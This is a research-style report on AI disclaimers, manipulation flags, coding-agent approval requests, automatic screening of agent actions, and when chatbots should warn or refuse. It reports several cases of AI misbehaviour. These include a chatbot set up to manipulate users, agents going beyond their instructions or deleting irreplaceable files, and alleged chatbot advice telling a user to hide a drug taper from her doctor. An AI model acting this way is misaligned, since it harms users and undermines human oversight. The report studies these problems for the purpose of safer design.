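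This effect is much larger than those found in trials of general disclaimers. But DISARM combined a general warning with specific flags, and no group got the warning alone, so we can't tell how much the flags added. People with DISARM also rated the chatbot lower on everything the researchers asked about, including how capable it was. That was reasonable, because everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot set up to mislead them, but it means the results don't show how often a mistaken flag would lead people to reject good advice.

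The tags were also more accurate than a real product could easily make them. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took the tags from that plan. When two members of Smith's team tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored between 0.35 and 0.49, and the classifier between 0.01 and 0.11.

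Until classifiers improve, an interface like this needs access to the chatbot's instructions or plans. A company could use the interface to catch manipulation it didn't intend. The interface offers little protection against a company that manipulates its users on purpose, because that company controls the access.

### Rarer errors in ordinary use

All of these experiments exposed people to far more errors or manipulation than an ordinary product would. The AI was wrong on half of the questions in the experiments by Kim and by Yazan. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. In the second car experiment, one task in three was likely to produce an error, and everyone in the DISARM experiment faced a manipulative chatbot. Researchers need many errors to measure an effect in a session that lasts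 perhaps half an hour.

Such errors can disappear quickly. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them correctly, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves.

Which design works best can depend on how often the AI is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right half the time, people who got sources alone answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, and those who also got an explanation answered 51.5% correctly. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 69.2% correctly with sources alone and 74.2% with both. The explanation makes people accept more wrong answers and more right ones, which would help overall when nine in ten answers are right.

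People probably wouldn't keep reacting this way for long, though. Someone who has opened the sources behind fifty correct answers has less reason to open the next one. They may also stop noticing red highlights, especially as the model improves and more of the flags are false alarms. A single session is too short to show either change.

There is little evidence from working products on this question. Blanchard and colleagues found that direct studies of how people use organisations' AI advisers in real settings were still rare in June 2026. They also doubted that organisations would readily highlight the uncertain words in their own systems' answers, or admit that no data supported an answer. The makers of legal research tools that flag individual cases could run the kind of trial suggested earlier for disclaimers, recording how often lawyers with and without the flags open a doubtful case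 and go on to cite it.

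## Do people read the approval requests of AI agents?

People often approve an AI agent's requests without reading them closely. In the largest experiment so far, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one dangerous command among routine requests, and 86% approved it.

Like a browser's certificate warnings, approval requests stop the user's work and nearly always concern something harmless. But they are far more frequent. A developer using a coding agent may have to answer dozens a day, rather than one a month.

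### One session with a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an invoicing program that prints dates in the wrong format. The agent reads the program's files without asking, since reading changes nothing. It then asks to edit a file, to run the program's tests, and to download a newer date library. The tests fail, so it asks to edit a second file and run them again, and this time they pass. Finally, it asks to delete a folder called "old_invoices", which it has mistaken for leftover test data but which holds the only copies of last year's invoices.

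The developer has approved five harmless requests, and the sixth looks just like them and arrives when the job seems finished. Claude Code worked roughly this way when Anthropic launched an automatic alternative to these requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file change and every shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system.

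### Windows and Android

Operating systems had the same problem earlier. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, introduced User Account Control, a box that asked for permission when a program wanted to change protected parts of the computer. Microsoft reported in 2008 that people approved about nine in ten of these requests, and its engineers worried that people were approving them out of habit. By default, Windows 7 stopped asking about many changes that users made to Windows' own settings. This reduced the number of prompts, but we can't infer from that whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

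Until 2015, Android listed an app's permissions before the user installed it. In a 2012 study led by Adrienne Porter Felt, only 17% of participants paid attention to that list during an installation. Android 6 replaced the list with separate requests that appeared when an app first needed something, such as the camera. Users could be interrupted several times per app, but each request concerned one permission and appeared when its purpose was easier to see. In a 2017 study, Bonné and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of these requests. They refused about one in six, which suggests that they were making choices, but the two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much attention improved.

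### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the second figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

People may be approving requests without reading them, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of that. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejected only that one would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read anything would approve 100%. People also reject harmless commands they don't want, and differences in how often they do so would easily hide that tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to a second AI model instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without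 synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model approves about 99% of them, which is a higher rate than Claude Code's users reach and can't be due to boredom.

The increase from 93% to 97% may have happened because users became less attentive or because the agent got better at proposing commands they want.

A more useful comparison is with the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, 39% of which users reject. The same people evidently object when they have something substantial to judge. But users often reject a plan only because it needs changes, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a request to run some tests.

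Many users also switch the requests off. New users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to be moving from judging each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

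By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval request. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming tool such as Python, which can do almost as much. People who write such rules evidently don't think most requests are worth answering.

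### What developers say they read

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

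In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. So the developer with the invoices might notice the word "delete" if they read that far.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lower for any single kind of action, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

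Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't significantly more careful about its actions. Of those who checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This matters because some actions leave no trace in the code, so the developer in the example could check both edits line by line without noticing that a folder was missing.

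Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

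### Catching one dangerous request

Surveys can't show how many dangerous requests people miss, so Anthropic ran an experiment. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

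About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This difference fits the habituation seen in the app-store experiment. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

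The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default. Developers working on their own code are probably more careful. But even if they caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly 60% of them.

People did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for the participants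 to decide. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

| Design | Requests per person | Out-of-scope requests approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model clears routine actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

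Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. When people had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would hardly mind, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The requests were also in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope, so people had regular reminders that something might be wrong. A developer, by contrast, may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one.

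Removing the routine requests didn't make people more careful with the others (second row). This is a little discouraging for designers who hope people will pay more attention to requests if there are fewer of them. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens over a month.

Reading closely doesn't guarantee that people catch errors either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden error. They fixed the error in only 28 of 71 tasks, and they were confident that the code was right in most of the tasks where they missed it. Successful participants took about 11 minutes on average, compared with about 6 for the others, and nobody can spend 11 minutes on every approval request.

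Some evidence also suggests that people who review agents' code at work become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people and found that as reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on the code. The approval rate for code written by humans fell in the same projects. Some reviewers may have learned which of an agent's changes they could trust, so the increase may not all be due to carelessness.

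### Limiting what the agent can do

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that lets an agent work freely within set limits. Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder, and OpenAI says it requests approval only when it needs to go outside the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland of the coding tool Cursor report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access. The two percentages don't show which sandbox is better, because the companies measured different things among different users.

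A sandbox's boundary doesn't always separate safe actions from harmful ones. With the invoicing program, a sandbox around the project folder would trigger an approval request for the harmless download but not for the deletion. Betts and colleagues also note that ordinary tests and build steps often need unexpected privileges. A strict sandbox can therefore break the agent's work, and loosening it reduces protection.

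### Grouping requests

An agent can ask the user to approve a whole plan at once, or save the user's answer as a rule for similar actions. A plan is more worth reading than a single command, which may be why Claude Code users reject so many plans. But a user who approves a plan may not know exactly what each step will do. If the plan for the invoicing program ended with "clean up old files", the developer could approve it without learning which folder the agent would delete.

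Rules can easily become too broad, as the Python rules show. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. People also may not want to decide in advance. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope requests. They may have felt that a request triggered by their own rule had already been checked, but the experiment didn't test that. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less certain.

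### Asking only before irreversible steps

This is close to what developers say they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. If the agent in the example had asked only about the deletion, the developer would have had one request to read instead of six.

Software has to recognise which steps are irreversible, and this is difficult. Deleting "old_invoices" is permanent only because no other copy exists, which the command doesn't show. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the destination is private but can leak secrets if it is public. A rare request should also look different from routine ones, or people may dismiss it out of habit.

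### Letting a second model screen requests

Automatic screening has produced the largest reductions in interruptions. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 actions would have interrupted the user, but only three did when a second model reviewed them. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats using a similar feature in Cursor are interrupted at least once.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943 instead of 937. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work.

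Screening models also make mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. If the developer had said "tidy up when you're done", the model might have let the agent delete the invoices.

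Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about a sixth of its blocks would be correct, and people tend to start ignoring alarms that are wrong this often. This matters less for auto mode because the block goes to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task without involving the user.

The main objection to automatic review is that it may be worse for people who do read their requests. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that automatic review does not guarantee security.

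Auto mode has nevertheless been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026, and Cursor has made its own version the default for new users. Users of these products will see fewer requests, so each request can include more detail. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. A request to delete the invoices could include the number of files, a few of their names, and a note that the agent had found no other copy.

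## When the risk falls on the user, should an AI system warn or refuse?

A warning is the right choice for a fairly narrow range of questions, where a mistake would be serious enough that the system shouldn't answer without a warning, but not so serious that it should refuse.

Safety engineers also use warnings sparingly. They first try to remove a hazard, then to put a guard between the hazard and people, and they warn only about the danger that remains. American children's medicines use all three methods. In 2011, manufacturers of acetaminophen, a common fever medicine, began replacing concentrated infant drops with a liquid of the same strength as the children's version, which removed the risk of parents confusing the two strengths. A syringe too small to hold an overdose is a guard, and the printed label is a warning. Ibuprofen drops kept their higher strength, so parents who use them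 still depend on the syringe and the label.

The order reflects how much each measure requires people to do. Removing the hazard protects even parents who never read warnings, a guard protects most careless parents, and a warning protects only those who heed it. American product law has a similar order. According to the trade journal In Compliance Magazine, a company must design its product to eliminate or minimise the risks of foreseeable use, and must also warn of the known or foreseeable risks that remain.

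### Browser errors with and without a way through

Browsers handle faulty certificates in much the same order. Chrome repairs some faults itself, by fetching certificates that a website failed to send. For many others, it shows a warning that users can click past, but on some websites the warning has no button for continuing.

A website can tell browsers to connect to it only securely, under a standard called HTTP Strict Transport Security. A browser that has received this instruction must block the site whenever its certificate fails and must not let the user bypass the block. Browsers also come with a built-in list of such sites, which protects people on their first visit.

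A browser can therefore let the user choose whether to continue on one site but refuse on another, even when the certificate fault is the same. This makes sense given what the user is likely to know. Someone who opens the settings page of their own printer may know that its certificate has always been faulty and that nobody is attacking the printer. A bank's customer seldom knows anything that would make it safe to continue, and has much more to lose. The bank has also committed to keeping its certificate valid, so a fault there is less likely to be due to the bank's own carelessness.

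Even a well-founded refusal can block people who are in no danger. If a laptop's date is wrong, the browser will lock its owner out of the bank's site even though nothing is wrong with the connection. Chrome's page about the clock helps because it tells the owner what to fix. A refusal without such advice would leave them stuck, and perhaps looking for a browser with weaker checks.

### The same order for an AI answer

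For an AI answer, removing the hazard means getting the answer right. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish measures that improve the system from measures that change how users respond to it. The first kind includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them, and human review before the answer reaches the user. Both work even if the user isn't paying attention. Human review is too slow for a parent at two in the morning, but the chatbot could look up the strength of the infant drops or ask the parent to read it from the bottle.

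If the parent can't find the strength, the chatbot can withhold only the number of millilitres, which is the dangerous part. It can still explain where the strength usually appears on a label, describe the symptoms that need a doctor, and suggest calling a pharmacist or a poison helpline. If it does give a volume, it can warn about any remaining uncertainty by saying that the figure assumes 40 milligrams per millilitre and that the parent should check this against the bottle.

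Withholding part of an answer has limits too. It works only if the system recognises which part is dangerous, and a chatbot that overlooked the word "drops" would withhold nothing. Some answers are also useless without the missing part, so the user will look for it elsewhere.

### Reasons to warn

Adults have a right to take risks with their own health and property. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes prevail over safety in American law. People may take part in risky activities and buy dangerous products, and public policy supports their access to cheaper but less safe options. On this view, an adult who wants to know how to fast for three days should get an honest account of the dangers and then decide.

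This argument is strong when the answer describes the risk correctly. It is weaker when the risk is that the answer is wrong, because someone who takes a double dose after a chatbot confused two medicines never chose to do so. The ibuprofen case is harder still, since the parent decides and the child bears the risk.

Users may also know something the system doesn't. A person who asks about taking more of a painkiller than the packet allows may have a doctor's prescription for the higher dose. The chatbot can't examine the patient or phone the surgery, and if it refuses every such question, it will refuse many people with a good reason to ask.

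Refusing also doesn't remove the user's need for an answer. Some people will call a doctor, but others have no doctor, can't afford one, or will ask a different chatbot. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for regulating chatbots, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to products with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. Without an industry-wide duty of care, one company's refusal may protect the company more than the user. The group wants to make such a duty law, which would leave fewer careless products to move to.

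### Reasons to refuse

The main argument for refusing is that many people won't act on a warning, and general disclaimers made no measurable difference in most trials. For most users, answering a dangerous question with a disclaimer therefore has the same effect as answering it without one.

The choice between warning and refusing matters most when the harm is grave or irreversible. People can learn from a chatbot's bad restaurant tips to check its next suggestion more carefully, but they can't learn from a fatal dose, and a long run of good answers beforehand may have made them less careful.

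Warnings also depend on the reader being able to weigh a risk, which a child or a person in crisis may be unable to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a survey in which 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI. It also cites the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. In conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and impaired reality, the chatbot did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional to teenagers in crisis.

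That finding supports refusing to continue a harmful conversation, but it doesn't support a bare refusal. A chatbot that answered every message about self-harm with "I can't help with that" would fail the same test, because it wouldn't direct anyone to help either.

### A simple model

Suppose an AI answer has a probability *p* of being wrong. A right answer brings the user a benefit *B*. A wrong one causes a loss *L*, unless the warning averts the harm, which it does for a share *h* of errors. Refusing brings no benefit and no loss. The average value of answering with a warning is then

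(1 − p)B − p(1 − h)L

and answering beats refusing when

(1 − p)B > p(1 − h)L

Suppose one answer in twenty is wrong (p = 0.05) and a correct answer provides one unit of benefit (B = 1). The expected benefit of answering is then 0.95. If a wrong answer does 10 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 even if nobody heeds the warning, so the system should answer. If a wrong answer does 30 units of harm, the expected loss without a warning is 1.5, so refusing is better than answering without one. A warning that prevents half of the harm cuts the expected loss to 0.75, which makes answering the better choice. If the warning prevents only a fifth of the harm, the expected loss is 1.2 and the system should still refuse.

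Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest share of errors that a warning has to avert:

h > 1 − (1 − p)B / (pL)

| Loss from a wrong answer (B = 1) | Share the warning must avert if 5% of answers are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | None |
| 30 | 37% | None |
| 100 | 81% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 90% |

In this table, the warning affects whether the system should answer only when the loss is moderate. If the loss is small, the system should answer even if nobody reads the warning, and if the loss is very large, hardly any warning is effective enough to justify answering. As models improve, the range in which the warning matters shifts toward larger losses. With a loss of 30, a warning is essential when 5% of answers are wrong but unnecessary when 1% are, so a company that still refuses a question because an older model often got it wrong may be refusing needlessly.

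Habituation can make refusing the better choice even if answering with a warning was right at first. The share of errors averted depends on how often people heed the warning and how often their checks find the error. In the app-store experiment, students heeded the unchanging warning 87% of the time at first and 55% after three weeks. If users heed a flag on AI answers at the same rates, and 57% of their checks find the error, the flag averts about 50% of the errors at first and 31% three weeks later. With a loss of 30, answering is right only if the flag averts at least 37%, so the company was right to answer at the start but should be refusing by the end. If adherence fell only to 76%, as it did with the changing design, the flag would still avert 43%, and answering would still be right.

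A real warning might lose its effect faster or more slowly than this, but a company still shouldn't use how well new users respond to the warning to justify answering instead of refusing.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is its assumption that a refusal has zero value. A refusal helps if the user then asks a pharmacist, but does harm if they turn to a worse source. With a loss of 30 and a warning that averts a fifth of the errors, answering has an average value of −0.25, so under the model, refusing is better. If the user would instead turn to a careless chatbot with a value of −0.5, answering does less harm than refusing.

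The model also leaves out the fact that a warning can make people reject good answers. If it makes them discard a quarter of the right ones, the average benefit falls from 0.95 to 0.71. A warning that averts half of the errors then no longer justifies giving an answer that carries a loss of 30 when wrong, because the remaining expected loss of 0.75 exceeds the benefit.

People in very different situations can also ask the same question. Suppose a wrong answer does 10 units of harm to each of 99 users and 2,000 units to the hundredth. The average harm is about 30 units. A company that looked only at the average might refuse everyone, or answer everyone with a warning. It would do better to have the chatbot ask about what puts the hundredth user at greater risk, such as age, pregnancy or another medicine, then answer the others and refer that user to a doctor.

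In practice, the company also has to estimate *p* for each kind of question, and confident errors are the hardest to estimate. The answer can also change *h*. If a chatbot tells users that they don't need a second opinion, they are less likely to act on a disclaimer that recommends one.

Finally, the model sums gains and losses but leaves out who has the right to decide. Two people with the same expected loss might deserve different treatment if one is an adult who understands the risk and the other is a child.

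### A routine question and a dangerous dose

An adult with a cold might ask a chatbot how long a cough usually lasts. If 5% of the answers are wrong and a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the expected harm is 0.25 and the expected benefit is 0.95, so the chatbot should answer. Refusing 1,000 such questions would deny people 950 right answers to prevent 50 wrong ones, most of which would do little harm.

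A few of those coughs will come from something more serious than a cold, so the most useful addition is a short list of symptoms that need a doctor, such as difficulty breathing. A general disclaimer doesn't provide that. In a pending lawsuit described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A chatbot that refused to discuss the symptoms and said nothing more could also delay care.

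An experiment by Bean and colleagues provides the nearest evidence of how much people lose when a chatbot needlessly refuses a health question. Members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with help from an AI model and others with whatever resources they would normally use, which is roughly what people fall back on after a refusal. Blanchard and colleagues report that those with AI were no better at identifying the condition or choosing what to do about it. They also did worse than the models did on their own.

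On those figures, a needless refusal would have done the average participant little harm. But the result doesn't justify refusing health questions in general, because it is an average over ten scenarios, the models were older than today's, and a person without a doctor or a good search engine may have much poorer resources than the participants had. The gap in performance between the models alone and the people using them also suggests that chatbots could help more if they drew the right information out of users.

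Suppose the dangerous question comes from someone with epilepsy who asks for a schedule to stop taking their medicine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a lawsuit over such a schedule, filed in California on 27 October 2026, whose claims no court has yet tested. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave Bowen Wan a plan for reducing her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero over about 25 days. She was 31, had lost her job, and worried that the drug was affecting her speech in interviews. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died about four weeks after the plan began, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

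OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. Her parents allege, but have not yet proved, that stopping the drug contributed to her death.

In the model, a warning can almost never justify answering when the loss is this large. If the loss were 10,000 times the benefit of the schedule, a warning would have to avert 99% of errors to justify answering, even if only one schedule in 100 were unsafe. The schedule also offered little benefit over the alternative, since, according to the complaint, Wan had a doctor's appointment 13 days after the plan began. The doctor could have considered another medicine and checked how she was responding.

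A detector that checked only the numbers might have found nothing wrong with the schedule. The American drug label, as EconoTimes summarises it, recommends reducing lamotrigine in stages over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took longer. If the allegations are right, the danger was in stopping the medicine without a doctor's knowledge. The system would have had to consider the whole conversation to recognise that.

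A flat refusal would also have been risky. According to the drug's label, stopping suddenly may increase seizures, and someone who gets no help with a tapering schedule might do that. A better response would refuse only to give the schedule, explain why the person should neither stop suddenly nor taper alone, and urge them to call the prescriber now and mention the speech problem.

We can't learn from lawsuits whether chatbots answer too many of these questions or too few. A person harmed by an answer may have a transcript to take to court, but a person who got no answer and then took the wrong dose may not even connect the mistake to the refusal. A company that learned only from lawsuits would therefore see much more of the harm from answering than of the harm from refusing.

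### What courts have made of disclaimers

Two court decisions bear on whether warnings protect the company. They reached opposite results, on very different facts.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

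The chatbot's reply contained a link to the page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have found the error with one click. The tribunal still considered it reasonable to trust the reply, writing that the airline had not explained why customers "should have to double-check" one part of its website against another. This weakens the argument that a link to the source shifts responsibility to the user. But the tribunal didn't discuss any disclaimer about chatbot errors, and Air Canada failed to produce the relevant contract terms. A company that displayed a clear warning and produced its terms might do better.

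OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman (2025) quotes the court's view that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output for "actual facts" without trying to verify it. The court reached this view partly because of the disclaimers, and it also took OpenAI's efforts to warn users into account when it considered whether the company had been at fault.

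Riehl was unusually well prepared as a reader because he knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things and that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The parent with the ibuprofen would have seen the same kind of disclaimer but would have had none of these other reasons for doubt.

OpenAI may not have needed the disclaimers to win. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court rejected the claim for three independent reasons. It found that the output was not defamatory, that OpenAI was not at fault, and that Walters could recover no damages. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss. Goldman thinks such a weak case offers only limited guidance, though he notes that this kind of lawsuit would be pointless if disclaimers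 were enough to defeat a defamation claim.

Courts have been less forgiving of professionals who use AI. Blanchard and colleagues cite several cases in which judges penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented, which the judges treated as a failure to check. The lawyers could easily have looked up the citations, just as Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's replies with its own policy. In both situations, responsibility fell on the party with the means and the duty to check, whether user or company.

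### Warnings in product liability

American law once gave warnings great weight in cases about injuries from products. Under an influential 1965 summary of the law, a product with a warning was not defective if it was safe for people who followed the warning, and the seller could assume that people would read and heed it. Research on warnings gives little support to that assumption.

The law article *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes the 1998 successor to that summary, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which is stricter. A manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

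In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for a man who could have avoided his injury by following a warning. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this. But other manufacturers had already adopted a safer design for the bead, the edge that grips the rim, and trial testimony indicated that it would have prevented the injury. The court held that an adequate warning did not by itself show that the tyre was free of defects.

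A chatbot that asks for a medicine's strength before giving a dose resembles the safer tyre. If one company's chatbot did this and another's only displayed a disclaimer, an injured user of the second could argue that a safer design was available. But the user would first have to persuade the court to apply product law to a chatbot's answer, and then prove that the answer caused the injury.

The European Union has settled part of this by legislation. Under its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), companies can be liable for defects without being at fault. The directive covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, including software and AI systems. According to its introductory recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The company also has to allow for foreseeable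 behaviour, including lapses in concentration and the way children use things.

A warning can still affect a company's liability. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), courts consider a product's labelling and instructions, among other circumstances, when deciding whether it is defective. They may also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a company might argue that ignoring a clear warning counts as fault. But the company can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to the injured person under the directive.

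The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare. The release of a newer, safer model wouldn't by itself make its predecessor defective. The recitals also exclude information as such from the definition of a product and give the content of e-books as an example, so a wrong dose in an e-book would fall outside the directive. A chatbot company might argue that a wrong dose in an answer is also just information, while the injured person would reply that defective software produced it, and the directive doesn't clearly settle which is right.

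American courts will face related questions in cases pending against OpenAI. Wan's parents are suing for negligence, product liability and wrongful death, among other claims. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. In another suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses, and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. If OpenAI relies on its disclaimers, the courts may have to decide how much weight to give a general instruction to check information when the chatbot allegedly encouraged the user not to check.

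### Protecting the company and protecting the user

A company's success in court is poor evidence that its warning works, because a disclaimer that most users ignore could still satisfy the legal test. In *Walters*, the court asked what a reasonable person in Riehl's position would have believed after repeated disclaimers, whereas an experiment would measure what people actually did after seeing one.

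A cautious lawyer might prefer a vague warning to a specific one. A specific warning, such as "this assistant often confuses infant drops with children's liquid", would help parents more, but it would also show that the company knew about the fault. The court in *Walters* held that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Another court might be less tolerant of a company that knew about one particular dangerous mistake, could have fixed it, and only warned about it.

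Refusals can serve the company in the same way. A chatbot that declines every question about doses exposes its maker to fewer claims, including from people it could have helped. To judge whether a refusal protects users, the company would have to find out how many then reached a pharmacist, how many guessed, and how many asked another chatbot.

The European rules give companies less reason to use vague wording, because a general disclaimer can't make a defective product legally safe. A company that expects to pay for injuries despite its disclaimer has more reason to have the chatbot ask which bottle the parent is holding.

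## When the risk falls on other people, can a warning replace a refusal?

A warning can replace a refusal when the possible harm to others is minor, or when the answer adds little to what anyone can easily find. It is a poor substitute when the possible harm is severe, because the person who would do the harm also decides whether to heed the warning.

Browser warnings work largely because obeying them is in the reader's interest. Someone who turns back from a fake bank site keeps their own money. A parent asking about ibuprofen wants the child to get the right dose, so a clearer warning could help. But someone who asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account can notice, understand and believe a warning and still want the instructions, and making the warning more conspicuous won't change that.

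A caveat also leaves the dangerous part of an answer intact. Instructions for getting into the account work just as well with "only do this with permission" written underneath.

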